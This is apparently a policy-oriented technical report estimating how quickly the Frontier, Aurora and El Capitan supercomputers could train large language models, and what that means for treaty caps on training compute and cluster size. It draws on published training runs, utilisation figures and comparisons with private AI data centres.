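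The Huginn team trained its model on Frontier in segments of up to 12 hours, adding more whenever the machine had time available, for a total of 21. Limits on job length therefore did not prevent a run of more than a week, and an inspector who checked jobs one by one would have seen 21 short ones. The team also had two failed starts. In the first, the model began to treat every token alike, and in the second it learned to ignore its own repeated passes. Both failures came from the model's design, and a group attempting a new kind of model on an exascale machine should expect to lose time to similar failures.

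Even Huginn used only about a seventh of the illustrative cap of 10^24 FLOP. The nearest precedent for a larger completed run is Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer with Nvidia chips and the same type of interconnect as Frontier. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), engineers first had to overcome storage bottlenecks and make the network stable, problems that a test of ten iterations would barely reveal.

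### Using a large part of the machine

The largest published speed test on Frontier used 32,768 GCDs, about 42 percent of the machine. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) ran it with AxoNN, their open-source training software, and sustained 1.38 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They doubled the size of the model each time they doubled the number of GCDs.

| GCDs | Share of Frontier | Parameters | Total speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | Reported utilisation | Without recomputation |
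|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.6% | 5 billion | 40 | 41% | 31% |
| 4,096 | 5% | 40 billion | 296 | 38% | 28% |
| 8,192 | 10% | 80 billion | 571 | 36% | 27% |
| 16,384 | 21% | 160 billion | 1,020 | 32% | 24% |
| 32,768 | 42% | 320 billion | 1,381 | 22% | 17% |

The last column adjusts for recomputed work. Singh and colleagues estimated that 8,192 GCDs would train the 80-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens in 25.5 days. By the 6-operation rule, this training takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so finishing it in that time requires 436 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The speed they reported is almost a third higher, as one would expect if they counted recomputed work. Multiplying by three-quarters removes that work from the count. Dash and colleagues also used recomputation but wrote that it made little difference to their count, which is surprising. If the same correction applies to them, their 32 percent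 becomes 24 percent.

By either count, Frontier loses efficiency quickly beyond about 16,000 GCDs. The first 16,384 delivered 1,020 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and the next 16,384 added only 361 × 10^15. Singh and colleagues attribute the decline to communication. Total speed was still rising, so a developer who wanted to finish one model quickly would still use the extra nodes.

Part of the difficulty is that the batch, the text used in each step, can't grow indefinitely. All the text in a batch contributes to a single correction, and beyond some size more text hardly improves it. In late 2023, the largest batch Dash and colleagues knew of that had been used to train an open model was 16 million tokens. Singh and colleagues used about 17 million in their largest test, or 512 tokens per GCD. The trillion-parameter test had 6,400 tokens per GCD and a model three times as large, so each GCD had far more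 arithmetic to do between exchanges of gradients.

The trillion-parameter recipe would hit the same limit on the whole machine. Frontier has room for 154 copies of the model, each using 512 GCDs. If each copy still processed 1,600 pieces of text, the batch would be about 505 million tokens, some 30 times the largest that Dash and colleagues knew of. If the batch stayed at 16 million tokens, each copy would get about 52 pieces of text for its 64 stages. Idle time would exceed working time, and the speed per GCD would fall by more than half. Other settings would reduce the idle time but increase communication. Dash and colleagues expected batch size to be a major obstacle to using a large part of Frontier.

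These results all come from short tests, so Lockwood's objection applies to AxoNN too. Singh and colleagues timed ten iterations and averaged the last eight. They also found that training on Frontier was unstable with Megatron-LM, a widely used code, and switched to another.

### Network, chip and memory limits

Researchers often blame Frontier's network for its low utilisation. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (Xu, Shafi and colleagues, 2025) compares a Frontier node with a DGX-A100, Nvidia's node for AI. Two GPUs in a DGX-A100 can exchange up to 600 gigabytes per second. On Frontier, two GCDs can exchange up to 200 within a package and 50 to 100 between packages. The DGX-A100 also has twice the bandwidth to other nodes, 200 gigabytes per second against 100.

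The second difference, in the connection between nodes, matters less than it seems because a DGX-A100 also does 1.6 times as much arithmetic as a Frontier node. For each unit of arithmetic, Frontier's connection is only about 20 percent slower. The gap inside the node is much larger, and it limits how finely the software can split a layer.

Singh and colleagues also tested AxoNN on Alps and on Perlmutter, a machine at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Nodes on all three machines have four network connections of the same speed, so the results help separate the effect of the network from that of the chips. The table compares reported utilisation in tests of a 40-billion-parameter model on 4,096 GPUs (GCDs on Frontier).

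| Machine | Accelerator | Peak per GB/s of network (10^12 FLOP/s) | Best matrix multiplication, share of peak | Training, share of peak | Training, share of best matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter | Nvidia A100 | 12.5 | 90% | 49% | 54% |
| Frontier | AMD MI250X | 15.3 | 65% | 38% | 58% |
| Alps | Nvidia H100 | 39.6 | 82% | 27% | 33% |

Frontier trails Perlmutter mainly because its chips fall further short of their nominal speed. In a plain matrix multiplication, with no communication, a GCD reached 125 trillion FLOP/s of its nominal 191.5 trillion. Huginn's team measured the same 125 trillion with newer software. Training reached a slightly higher share of achievable speed on Frontier than on Perlmutter, so the network does not hold Frontier back at this scale. It does seem to hold back Alps, whose faster chips share the same bandwidth, and El Capitan has nearly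 the same ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth as Alps.

The measured speed also allows a fairer comparison with Aurora, whose figure is measured too. At 125 trillion FLOP/s per GCD, all of Frontier could reach 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so Aurora is about 2.7 times as fast.

Communication still takes a lot of time when the software spreads a model's data widely. In one MatGPT test, Yin and colleagues sharded the optimizer state across 256 GCDs, and communication took about 40 percent of the running time. Huginn's layers did not need to be split, but its speed per GCD still fell from 109 trillion FLOP/s on one node to between 52 and 64 trillion on 512 nodes.

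Frontier's GCDs have about 5 petabytes of memory between them, hundreds of times what a trillion-parameter model needs. But each GCD has only 64 gigabytes, so the software has to split large models across GCDs, which creates traffic between them.

Memory also determines how small a job can be for *post-training*, the further training of an existing model. Singh and colleagues continued training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 128 GCDs (16 nodes, or about 25 H100-equivalents) to study how models memorise text. Their experiment was brief, but a cluster cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents would not restrict a job of that size even without an exemption.

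### How much better software recovers

Xu and colleagues showed that training speed depends heavily on fitting the software to Frontier's wiring. They started from full sharding, in which every GCD must fetch slices of each layer from GCDs across the whole job. An existing method called ZeRO++ compresses these messages and keeps an extra copy of the parameters inside each node. Adapting it to AMD's chips raised speed per GCD by up to 40.5 percent. They then kept each copy of the parameters within one package and each set of gradients within one node, and spread only the optimizer state across the whole job. This raised speed by up to another 70.7 percent, for a combined gain of about 140 percent.

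The gains are real, but they were measured against a method that suits Frontier badly, so a run that was already well tuned would gain less. Xu and colleagues tested models of 10 and 20 billion parameters on at most 384 GCDs, less than half a percent of the machine. Their method works best up to about 36 billion parameters, because two GCDs must hold all the model's parameters between them. These results are little evidence of how a trillion-parameter run on thousands of nodes would perform.

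Some losses have simpler causes. Singh and colleagues found that AMD's library ran one type of matrix multiplication at 6 percent of peak, while other types reached 55 percent. Their software now times three versions of each multiplication during the first batch and keeps the fastest. For the 320-billion-parameter model, this cut the computation time per batch by more than half, from 30 seconds to 13.

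Mixture-of-experts models are even harder to train efficiently. The software sends every token to several small subnetworks, called experts, which may be on different nodes. In *X-MoE*, Yuan, Dash and colleagues (2025) found that standard software for such models ran at less than 10 trillion FLOP/s per GCD, about 5 percent of peak. In one configuration, up to three-quarters of the tokens it sent were duplicates. Their own software sends only one copy of a token to each node that needs it, then distributes it to the experts there. On 1,024 GCDs, it could train models of up to 545 billion parameters, ten times the previous limit. It was also up to 1.42 times as fast as earlier systems. If that gain applies to the standard software's speed above, utilisation was still below 8 percent. Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic for a given number of parameters, which offsets some of the loss.

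AMD's software has improved since most of these tests. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes training a mixture-of-experts model on 12 trillion tokens with MI300X chips, and concludes that AMD hardware is now ready for large-scale training. This is more relevant to El Capitan, whose chips are closely related to the MI300X, than to Frontier, which has older chips and a different network from the one used in the paper.

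With 90 percent of its nodes available, Frontier would train at about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s if it matched AxoNN's 17 percent of peak, and at 4.1 × 10^18 if better software raised that to 30 percent. Negotiators checking whether an exemption creates loopholes should use the higher figure, because a determined government could assign its best engineers to improving the software.

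## What training on Aurora and El Capitan has shown

Researchers have trained several language models to completion on Aurora, but all were small and none used more than 5 percent of the machine. A weather model has run on nearly all of it, and its speed suggests that the 30 percent utilisation assumed above may be too low for Aurora. Very little public information is available about El Capitan, so outsiders have to judge it mostly from other machines with similar chips or the same type of interconnect.

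### Intel's Mula models

In April 2026, Intel engineers published *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of training five language models, called Mula, on Aurora. Two of them went through a complete dataset of 4 trillion tokens on 3,072 tiles (Intel's term for the halves of a GPU), which make up 256 nodes, or 2.4 percent of the machine.

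Mula-1B is an ordinary, or dense, model, so all of its 1.3 billion parameters take part in the arithmetic for every token. Mula-7B-A1B is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers contains 64 small subnetworks, the experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The token goes only to the eight experts with the highest scores, and the layer combines their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The model stores 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion on any one token. Counting only the parameters in use, each of the two models needed

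6 × (1.3 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP

Vooturi and colleagues compared both with OLMoE, an Allen Institute for AI model with the same design as Mula-7B-A1B. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Mula-1B | Mula-7B-A1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.9 | 47.3 | 50.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 39.6 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 67.7 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
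| Average of nine tests | 60.3 | 67.0 | 68.5 |

OLMoE's small lead is unsurprising, because it trained on 1.3 passes through the same dataset, while Mula-7B-A1B trained on one. Mula-7B-A1B also stayed close to OLMoE's scores throughout training. This is good evidence that Aurora and its new software do the arithmetic correctly, which a short speed test cannot establish.

The two Mula models used the same amount of computing, but the mixture of experts scored 6.7 points higher on average than the dense model. It matched the dense model's final average after about 500 billion tokens, an eighth of the training. A training cap in FLOP limits only the amount of arithmetic, so developers with a better design can build a stronger model under the same cap.

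The other three Mula models have 20, 100 and 220 billion parameters, and use between 2.4 and 10 billion of them per token. Vooturi and colleagues wanted to show that their software could handle models of this size, and stopped each run at 100 billion tokens. The largest model therefore took only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of what each of the two small ones needed. It saw less than half a token per parameter, so it is more a demonstration of the software than a usable model.

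Much of the engineering went into the experts. Standard software computes them separately, and each one is too small to keep a GPU busy. The Intel engineers merged the experts' matrices so that a tile could process all of its experts in one operation. With related changes, this made training Mula-7B-A1B 1.71 times as fast. For the larger models, they also spread the optimizer state more evenly across the tiles, and the combined changes made training 1.35 to 1.51 times as fast. Sending every token to all twelve tiles in a node was faster than sending it only to the tiles with the right experts, because Intel's communication library handles regular traffic better. These speedups are relative to off-the-shelf code, so they do not measure how close the final software came to the hardware's limits.

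### Scaling efficiency is not utilisation

Vooturi and colleagues ran the 220-billion-parameter model on between 384 and 12,288 tiles and reported a scaling efficiency of around 90 percent at the largest size. Like the scaling figure for Aurora's HPL run, this one compares the software only with itself:

scaling efficiency = speed per tile in the large run ÷ speed per tile in the smallest run

Vooturi and colleagues did not give a speed in FLOP/s, so their scaling result cannot be converted into utilisation. A scaling efficiency of about 90 percent could mean that utilisation fell from 40 percent of peak in the smallest run to about 36 percent in the largest, or from 10 percent to 9 percent.

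The test also increased the batch size as it used more tiles. One copy of the model occupies 96 tiles, so the number of copies rose from 4 to 128, and each step processed more text. The batch-size limit that affects Frontier would eventually prevent further increases on Aurora too. The largest run used 12,288 tiles, less than 10 percent of Aurora's 127,488. On Frontier, efficiency fell most sharply when a job grew from a fifth of the machine to two-fifths, a range that the Mula test did not reach.

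### AuroraGPT

In 2023, Intel announced plans with Argonne for scientific language models of up to a trillion parameters. Argonne's own project, AuroraGPT, has so far finished much smaller ones. *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025) shows a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens and, more recently, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 7 trillion. Each took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, because the smaller model used 3.5 times as many tokens.

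The 7-billion-parameter run used 64 nodes, or 0.6 percent of Aurora. Those nodes would have needed six days even at the full measured speed of their GPUs, and about three weeks at 30 percent utilisation. A run like this can continue for weeks while other users run simulations on the rest of the machine. For the 2-billion-parameter model, Foreman shows runs on 256 and 520 nodes, both stable through 7 trillion tokens.

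The early work on Aurora was slow. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT*, the team adapted the design of Meta's Llama 3 by changing the sizes of its inner layers to suit Aurora's hardware, then had to overcome instabilities in the first runs. Assigning text to batches took about an hour for 2 trillion tokens, until the developers cut it to two minutes. Foreman lists the network and a file system that other users can slow down among the remaining difficulties on 10,000 nodes.

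The project plans to train models of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, each on about 2 trillion tokens. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times the illustrative cap of 10^24. Training it would take about eight days on all of Aurora at the speed assumed earlier. Argonne's public plans could therefore breach such a cap, and negotiators would have to decide whether an exemption covers them.

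### A weather model on nearly all of Aurora

The best evidence of how fast all of Aurora can train comes from AERIS, a weather-forecasting model. Like language models, it is a transformer, a neural network made mostly of large matrix multiplications. Foreman reports that training sustained about 10.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 120,960 tiles, or 95 percent of the machine.

Its utilisation depends on which peak one uses. *AERIS* (2025) gives a peak of 458 trillion FLOP/s per GPU in BF16, while the nominal peak is 839 trillion and the measured peak is 420 trillion.

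| Peak per GPU (10^12 FLOP/s) | Utilisation of AERIS |
|---|---|
| 839 (nominal) | 20% |
| 458 (*AERIS*) | 37% |
| 420 (measured) | 40% |

The speed is the same in every row, and it is 40 percent above the 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s assumed for Aurora earlier.

A language model might not do as well. The AERIS software splits each weather map across many tiles, so it can use a large machine without an enormous batch. A passage of text is usually much smaller than a high-resolution map of the globe, so there is less to split. The result also comes from a scaling test, and Aurora might not hold that speed for weeks. Negotiators who want a cautious estimate of what a determined government could do should still use about 10 × 10^18 FLOP/s for Aurora.

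### What is public about El Capitan

No published account describes anyone training a language model from scratch on El Capitan, though the laboratories clearly intend to train models of some kind. In AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights* (2025), Rob Neely, who directs the weapons simulation programme that paid for the machine, said the laboratories "will be using the system for large-scale AI training and inference". Later that year, insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025) reported that a Sandia researcher said Torchtitan, Meta's open-source training software, scaled well on El Capitan, but the researcher's statement gave no speed or number of chips.

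*Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) describes the AI services at Livermore's computing centre, which include hosted open-weight models, coding assistants, document search, and hardware for training or fine-tuning models on laboratory data. It names no language model that the laboratory has trained from scratch. El Capitan does classified work, so the lack of published training runs is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

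Sandia National Laboratories (2026) presented tests of *federated* training, in which Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos each train a model on their own documents and then combine the results. As a baseline, researchers trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 further on 64 MI300A chips, the type used in El Capitan. Two passes over 2 billion tokens took 38 hours. That is about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of roughly 20 percent. The tests used three machines smaller than El Capitan, and the federated version of the 70-billion-parameter run was still in progress. Federated training would complicate a training cap, because inspectors at one laboratory would see only part of the computing that went into the model.

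Common Pile's *Comma v0.1-2T* describes a much larger run on the same chip, in which 512 MI300As trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed text. Training took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the same as for each AuroraGPT model. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), the paper behind the model, states that part of the work was done under Livermore's contract with the Energy Department. Neither source names the machine. Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified counterpart, is an obvious candidate, but the weapons laboratories also have smaller MI300A clusters.

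Comma averaged 57.4 percent on eleven tests, between Llama 2 (55.8) and DeepSeekLLM (58.8), two models with similar training budgets. So MI300A chips can train a model that performs about as well as others with similar budgets. But the run used 512 chips, about 1 percent of the number in El Capitan, and gives little evidence of how training would perform on the full machine.

### Indirect evidence from ZAYA1

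Training on the MI300X, AMD's related AI chip, is better documented. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* describes how the AI company Zyphra, with AMD and IBM, trained ZAYA1, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters, of which it uses 760 million per token. Zyphra trained the model on 12 trillion tokens, then on 2.2 trillion more to teach it to handle longer texts and to reason. Training took about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP in total. ZAYA1 outperformed Llama 3 8B and OLMoE in reasoning, mathematics and coding.

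Zyphra's cluster suits AI training better than El Capitan does. Its MI300X chips have eight GPU dies each, compared with six in El Capitan's MI300A chips, so each can do a third more arithmetic. Each also has twice the network bandwidth.

| | Zyphra's cluster | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per node | 8 MI300X | 4 MI300A |
| 16-bit peak per chip (10^12 FLOP/s) | 1,307 | 981 |
| Memory per chip | 192 GB | 128 GB, shared with the CPU cores |
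| Network bandwidth per chip | 50 GB/s | 25 GB/s |
| Peak per GB/s of network (10^12 FLOP/s) | 26 | 39 |

Zyphra also had a separate network for storage, so reading data and saving the model did not interfere with training traffic. ZAYA1 is small enough for one chip to hold all its parameters, so for most of the training the engineers divided only the optimizer state between chips. They did not have to split layers between chips or build a pipeline, which a team training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on El Capitan would have to do. ZAYA1 is therefore good evidence that AMD's chips and basic software work over a long run, but weak evidence about El Capitan's speed at full scale.

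### A 70-billion-parameter model on a Swiss science machine

Apertus, the Swiss model mentioned in the previous section, is an example of what can be trained on a public science machine. Its developers used Alps, which also runs climate and weather models. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports a 16-bit peak of 10.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for Alps. That is about 70 percent of Frontier's peak and a quarter of El Capitan's.

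The main run lasted roughly three months and used over 6 million GPU-hours, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*. In scaling tests each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second. If the main run kept up that rate, the totals were about

(6 × 10^6 GPU-hours) × 3,600 × 723 ≈ 15.6 × 10^12 tokens

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The same rate equals 304 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 31 percent of peak, which supports the 30 percent assumed earlier. The rate was measured on jobs using up to 4,096 GPUs, 38 percent of the machine.

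The engineers also reported about 80 percent scaling efficiency on 4,096 GPUs. Their test was harder than the one behind Mula's 90 percent, because they held the batch at 16.8 million tokens while adding GPUs, which left each GPU less work between data exchanges. A developer who wants to finish one model sooner faces the same problem.

Alps also shows how quickly an operator can switch a science machine to AI work. Its management software divides the nodes into separate platforms for simulation, weather forecasting and machine learning. Staff can move nodes between platforms by changing labels and reconfiguring the software, as they did during the Apertus campaign to meet release deadlines. A treaty that exempted only the "science part" of such a machine would depend on a setting the operator can change.

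### Keeping a long run going

Rare faults become common when thousands of chips work on one job. Engineers training Apertus further by reinforcement learning found a bug in which two programs on a node sometimes picked the same network port. The chance of a clash was about 0.6 percent at small scale but roughly 78 percent on 256 nodes. These figures are consistent with an independent 0.6 percent chance of failure on each node, since 1 − 0.994^256 ≈ 0.79.

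The main protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimizer state from which training can restart. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means losing more work in each crash. The Apertus team balanced the two with the Young–Daly formula:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time lost per save × average time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint takes 20 seconds and something fails every 15 hours, the best interval between saves is about 24 minutes. The team saved every 250 steps, which is also about 24 minutes on 4,096 GPUs.

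A crash can also happen during a save, so Vooturi and colleagues kept two checkpoints on Aurora and always overwrote the older one. They also saved copies of the parameters alone, which take an eighth of the space, so they could go back further if the model stopped learning properly. Their jobs started with spare nodes, and when a node failed, the software restarted the run with a spare in its place.

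Some faults corrupt a run without stopping it. On Aurora, a damaged node could keep working while producing meaningless values, which would spread to the whole model at the next exchange. The Mula software checks every tile for such values and replaces the node if it finds any. Zyphra had a similar problem: the model's error jumped suddenly about once a week. Its monitoring system restarted the run each time, until engineers traced the jumps to a single faulty GPU. Network links also reset occasionally, which froze the run for one to three minutes.

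On a shared science machine, system software and other users cause much of the trouble. Early Apertus runs on Alps varied widely in speed because unrelated jobs were using the same file system, so the engineers moved the training data to faster storage. A storm also interrupted the machine's lake-water cooling. A bug in the operating system often crashed nodes during long jobs, although developers had published a fix in 2022. Another bug left copies of files in GPU memory, which can happen on Alps because its CPUs and GPUs share memory. El Capitan's chips also share memory, so a team there might have similar problems.

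The whole campaign took about eight months, and preparations had begun in 2024. A team attempting its first large run on an exascale machine might need as long, which would add far more to its breakout time than the training itself. But each published run shortens the preparation for the next. The Apertus engineers and their industry partners traced one slowdown to a flaw in libfabric, a communication library for the Slingshot interconnect, which Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan also use. The corrected version is now public.

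### How much computing the completed runs used

Oak Ridge also hosted a run of similar size on Summit, which is older than Frontier. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained there on a trillion tokens, using Nvidia V100 chips. The table compares this run with the largest completed runs on newer machines, again using the 32-billion equivalent for Huginn.

| Model | Machine | Parameters in use | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
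|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mula-1B | Aurora | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Mula-7B-A1B | Aurora | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | Summit | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| AuroraGPT-7B | Aurora | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| AuroraGPT-2B | Aurora | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | Unnamed, with MI300A chips | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
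| Huginn | Frontier | 32 billion | 795 billion | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B | Alps | 70 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 |

Only Apertus exceeds the illustrative cap of 10^24 FLOP. It took about 44 times as much compute as Huginn, the largest of the American runs, although Alps, where it was trained, has a lower 16-bit peak than Frontier, Aurora or El Capitan. The American totals are small because the projects used a few percent of a machine for days or weeks. At their estimated training speeds, any of the three exascale systems could repeat the Apertus run in less time than it took on Alps.

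## How long the largest training runs would take on each machine

El Capitan could repeat the Apertus run in about a week, and Frontier could in less than three weeks. The largest training runs of 2026 are around 150 times bigger than Apertus and would take years on any of the three machines. But a strict training cap would also forbid much smaller runs, some of which El Capitan could finish in a day.

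### The formula and the times

The time a run takes is

time = training FLOP ÷ (peak throughput × utilisation × share of the machine available)

With 30 percent utilisation and 90 percent of its nodes in use, El Capitan would deliver 43.6 × 10^18 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 11.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 850,000 seconds, or just under ten days.

The table gives a range of training times for each machine, still assuming that 90 percent of the nodes are available. The slow end assumes 15 percent utilisation, about what the largest tests on Frontier suggest for a whole machine. The fast end assumes 30 percent for Frontier and El Capitan and 40 percent for Aurora, the rate the AERIS weather model reached. The Aurora figure is a percentage of the machine's measured speed, not its data-sheet peak.

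| Training compute (FLOP) | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.8–5.7 days | 1.2–3.2 days | 1.0–2.0 days |
| 10^25 | 28–57 days | 12–32 days | 10–20 days |
| 10^26 | 9.3–18.7 months | 3.9–10.5 months | 3.2–6.5 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 3.9–7.8 years | 1.6–4.4 years | 1.3–2.7 years |
| 10^27 | 7.8–15.5 years | 3.3–8.8 years | 2.7–5.4 years |

With every node working, El Capitan's best times would fall to 21 hours for 10^24 FLOP and under 15 months for 5 × 10^26. Training partly in FP8 could shorten them further. If it made El Capitan one and a half times as fast, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 11 months.

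Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At the fast end of the range, El Capitan would need three weeks to train GPT-4 and just over five weeks to train Llama 3.1 405B. Frontier would need two months for GPT-4 and three and a half months for Llama 3.1 405B.

Mixture-of-experts models could take longer than the table suggests. The best software for them on Frontier probably ran below 8 percent of peak, and at that rate a run of 10^25 FLOP would take at least three and a half months. Software caused most of the lost performance, so better engineering could recover some of it.

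### The largest runs of 2026

Companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates it either from the hardware and how long the developer used it, or by counting operations as in the 6-operation rule. When a company gives too little information for either method, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tested that approach on models whose compute was known and found it wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such an error would change the time in the table by the same factor.

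In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, The New York Times has since put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. The same series of figures gives 18 quintillion for GPT-1, which matches the usual FLOP estimate for that model, so "calculations" almost certainly means FLOP. In a full year at the fast end, Frontier could complete 13 percent of a 10^27 FLOP run, Aurora 30 percent and El Capitan 37 percent.

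The largest training runs will probably take longer and longer on these machines. Training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, while El Capitan's peak performance stays the same.

However, the largest run is a poor guide to how much compute a capable model needs. According to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and in many cases considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the biggest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the statement is only about "most" models. That seems right, but the statement also covers some models that advanced the frontier of capabilities when they were released. El Capitan could do 10^26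 FLOP in a little over three months.

Smaller runs now produce strong models too. MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI (2026) trained from scratch, is a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion per token. It scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, and 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The first stage of its training covered about 30 trillion tokens, or

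6 × (35 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is slightly less than Apertus. El Capitan could complete this stage in about six days at 30 percent utilisation, or twelve at 15 percent, though the later stages would take more time.

Compute and capability are only loosely linked, partly because developers differ in how well they use compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. A government that took over an exascale machine would need good methods as well as time on it.

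### The largest private clusters

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest AI data centre by computing capacity, with about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The table compares the three laboratory machines with the five largest sites and with Huawei Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. That site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

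| Data centre | H100-equivalents | Frontier's share of that | Aurora's | El Capitan's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1.9% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 19% | 33% | 54% |

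If all of Colossus 2 could work on one model at 30 percent utilisation, with 90 percent of its chips available, it would do 10^26 FLOP in three days and 10^27 in a month. Real runs there would take longer. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that operators can divide a site between users and run many jobs at once.

These shares may be too high for Frontier and Aurora. The figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* work out to 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second per H100-equivalent, which is an H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Frontier and Aurora have no FP8 mode, so their shares would halve in a comparison with a company that trained entirely in FP8. El Capitan's share is the same in 8 bits as in 16.

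The gap between El Capitan and the largest AI data centres is recent. When Livermore unveiled El Capitan in November 2024, it had 44 percent of the computing capacity of the largest, Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so El Capitan's share fell to 3 percent in two years. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would reduce that share to 1.2 percent.

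Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of AI computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies owned about 40 percent of the capacity in its dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The supercomputer rankings have largely missed this change because owners of private clusters have little reason to stop work and run HPL, the TOP500 benchmark. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls running it a distraction for them. According to *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026), the November 2026 TOP500 list had the fewest new systems in 33 years, while AI data centres absorbed new hardware. El Capitan can therefore rank second on that list and still be a small AI cluster.

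### What changes under a cap

Today, anyone who wants to train a very large model has no reason to use El Capitan, because they could rent part of a private cluster. An agreement that shut down or monitored private clusters would remove that better option but leave exempt machines such as El Capitan as they are.

The illustrative caps used earlier are 10^24 FLOP for a training run and 1,000 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster. Frontier has 15 times the computing capacity that the cluster cap allows, Aurora 27 times and El Capitan 44 times. The next table compares El Capitan with the largest cluster that anyone else could run without monitors, assuming 30 percent utilisation for both.

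| Training compute (FLOP) | 1,000 H100-equivalents | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 39 days | 1 day |
| 10^25 | 13 months | 10 days |
| 10^26 | 11 years | 3.2 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 53 years | 16 months |

Someone violating the cap with a 10^26 FLOP run would have to keep it secret for about three months on El Capitan, compared with over a decade on an ordinary unmonitored cluster. In a year, El Capitan could do as much computation as 370 runs at the training cap.

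A government without an exempt machine would have to build a cluster, and other states could notice. According to Epoch AI, satellite images show land being cleared for Colossus 2 in February 2025, followed by the arrival of chillers, batteries and gas turbines. The first 278,000 H100-equivalents were running eight months later and cost about $9 billion. That was very fast for a site of its size. A cluster as small as El Capitan would be easier to hide.

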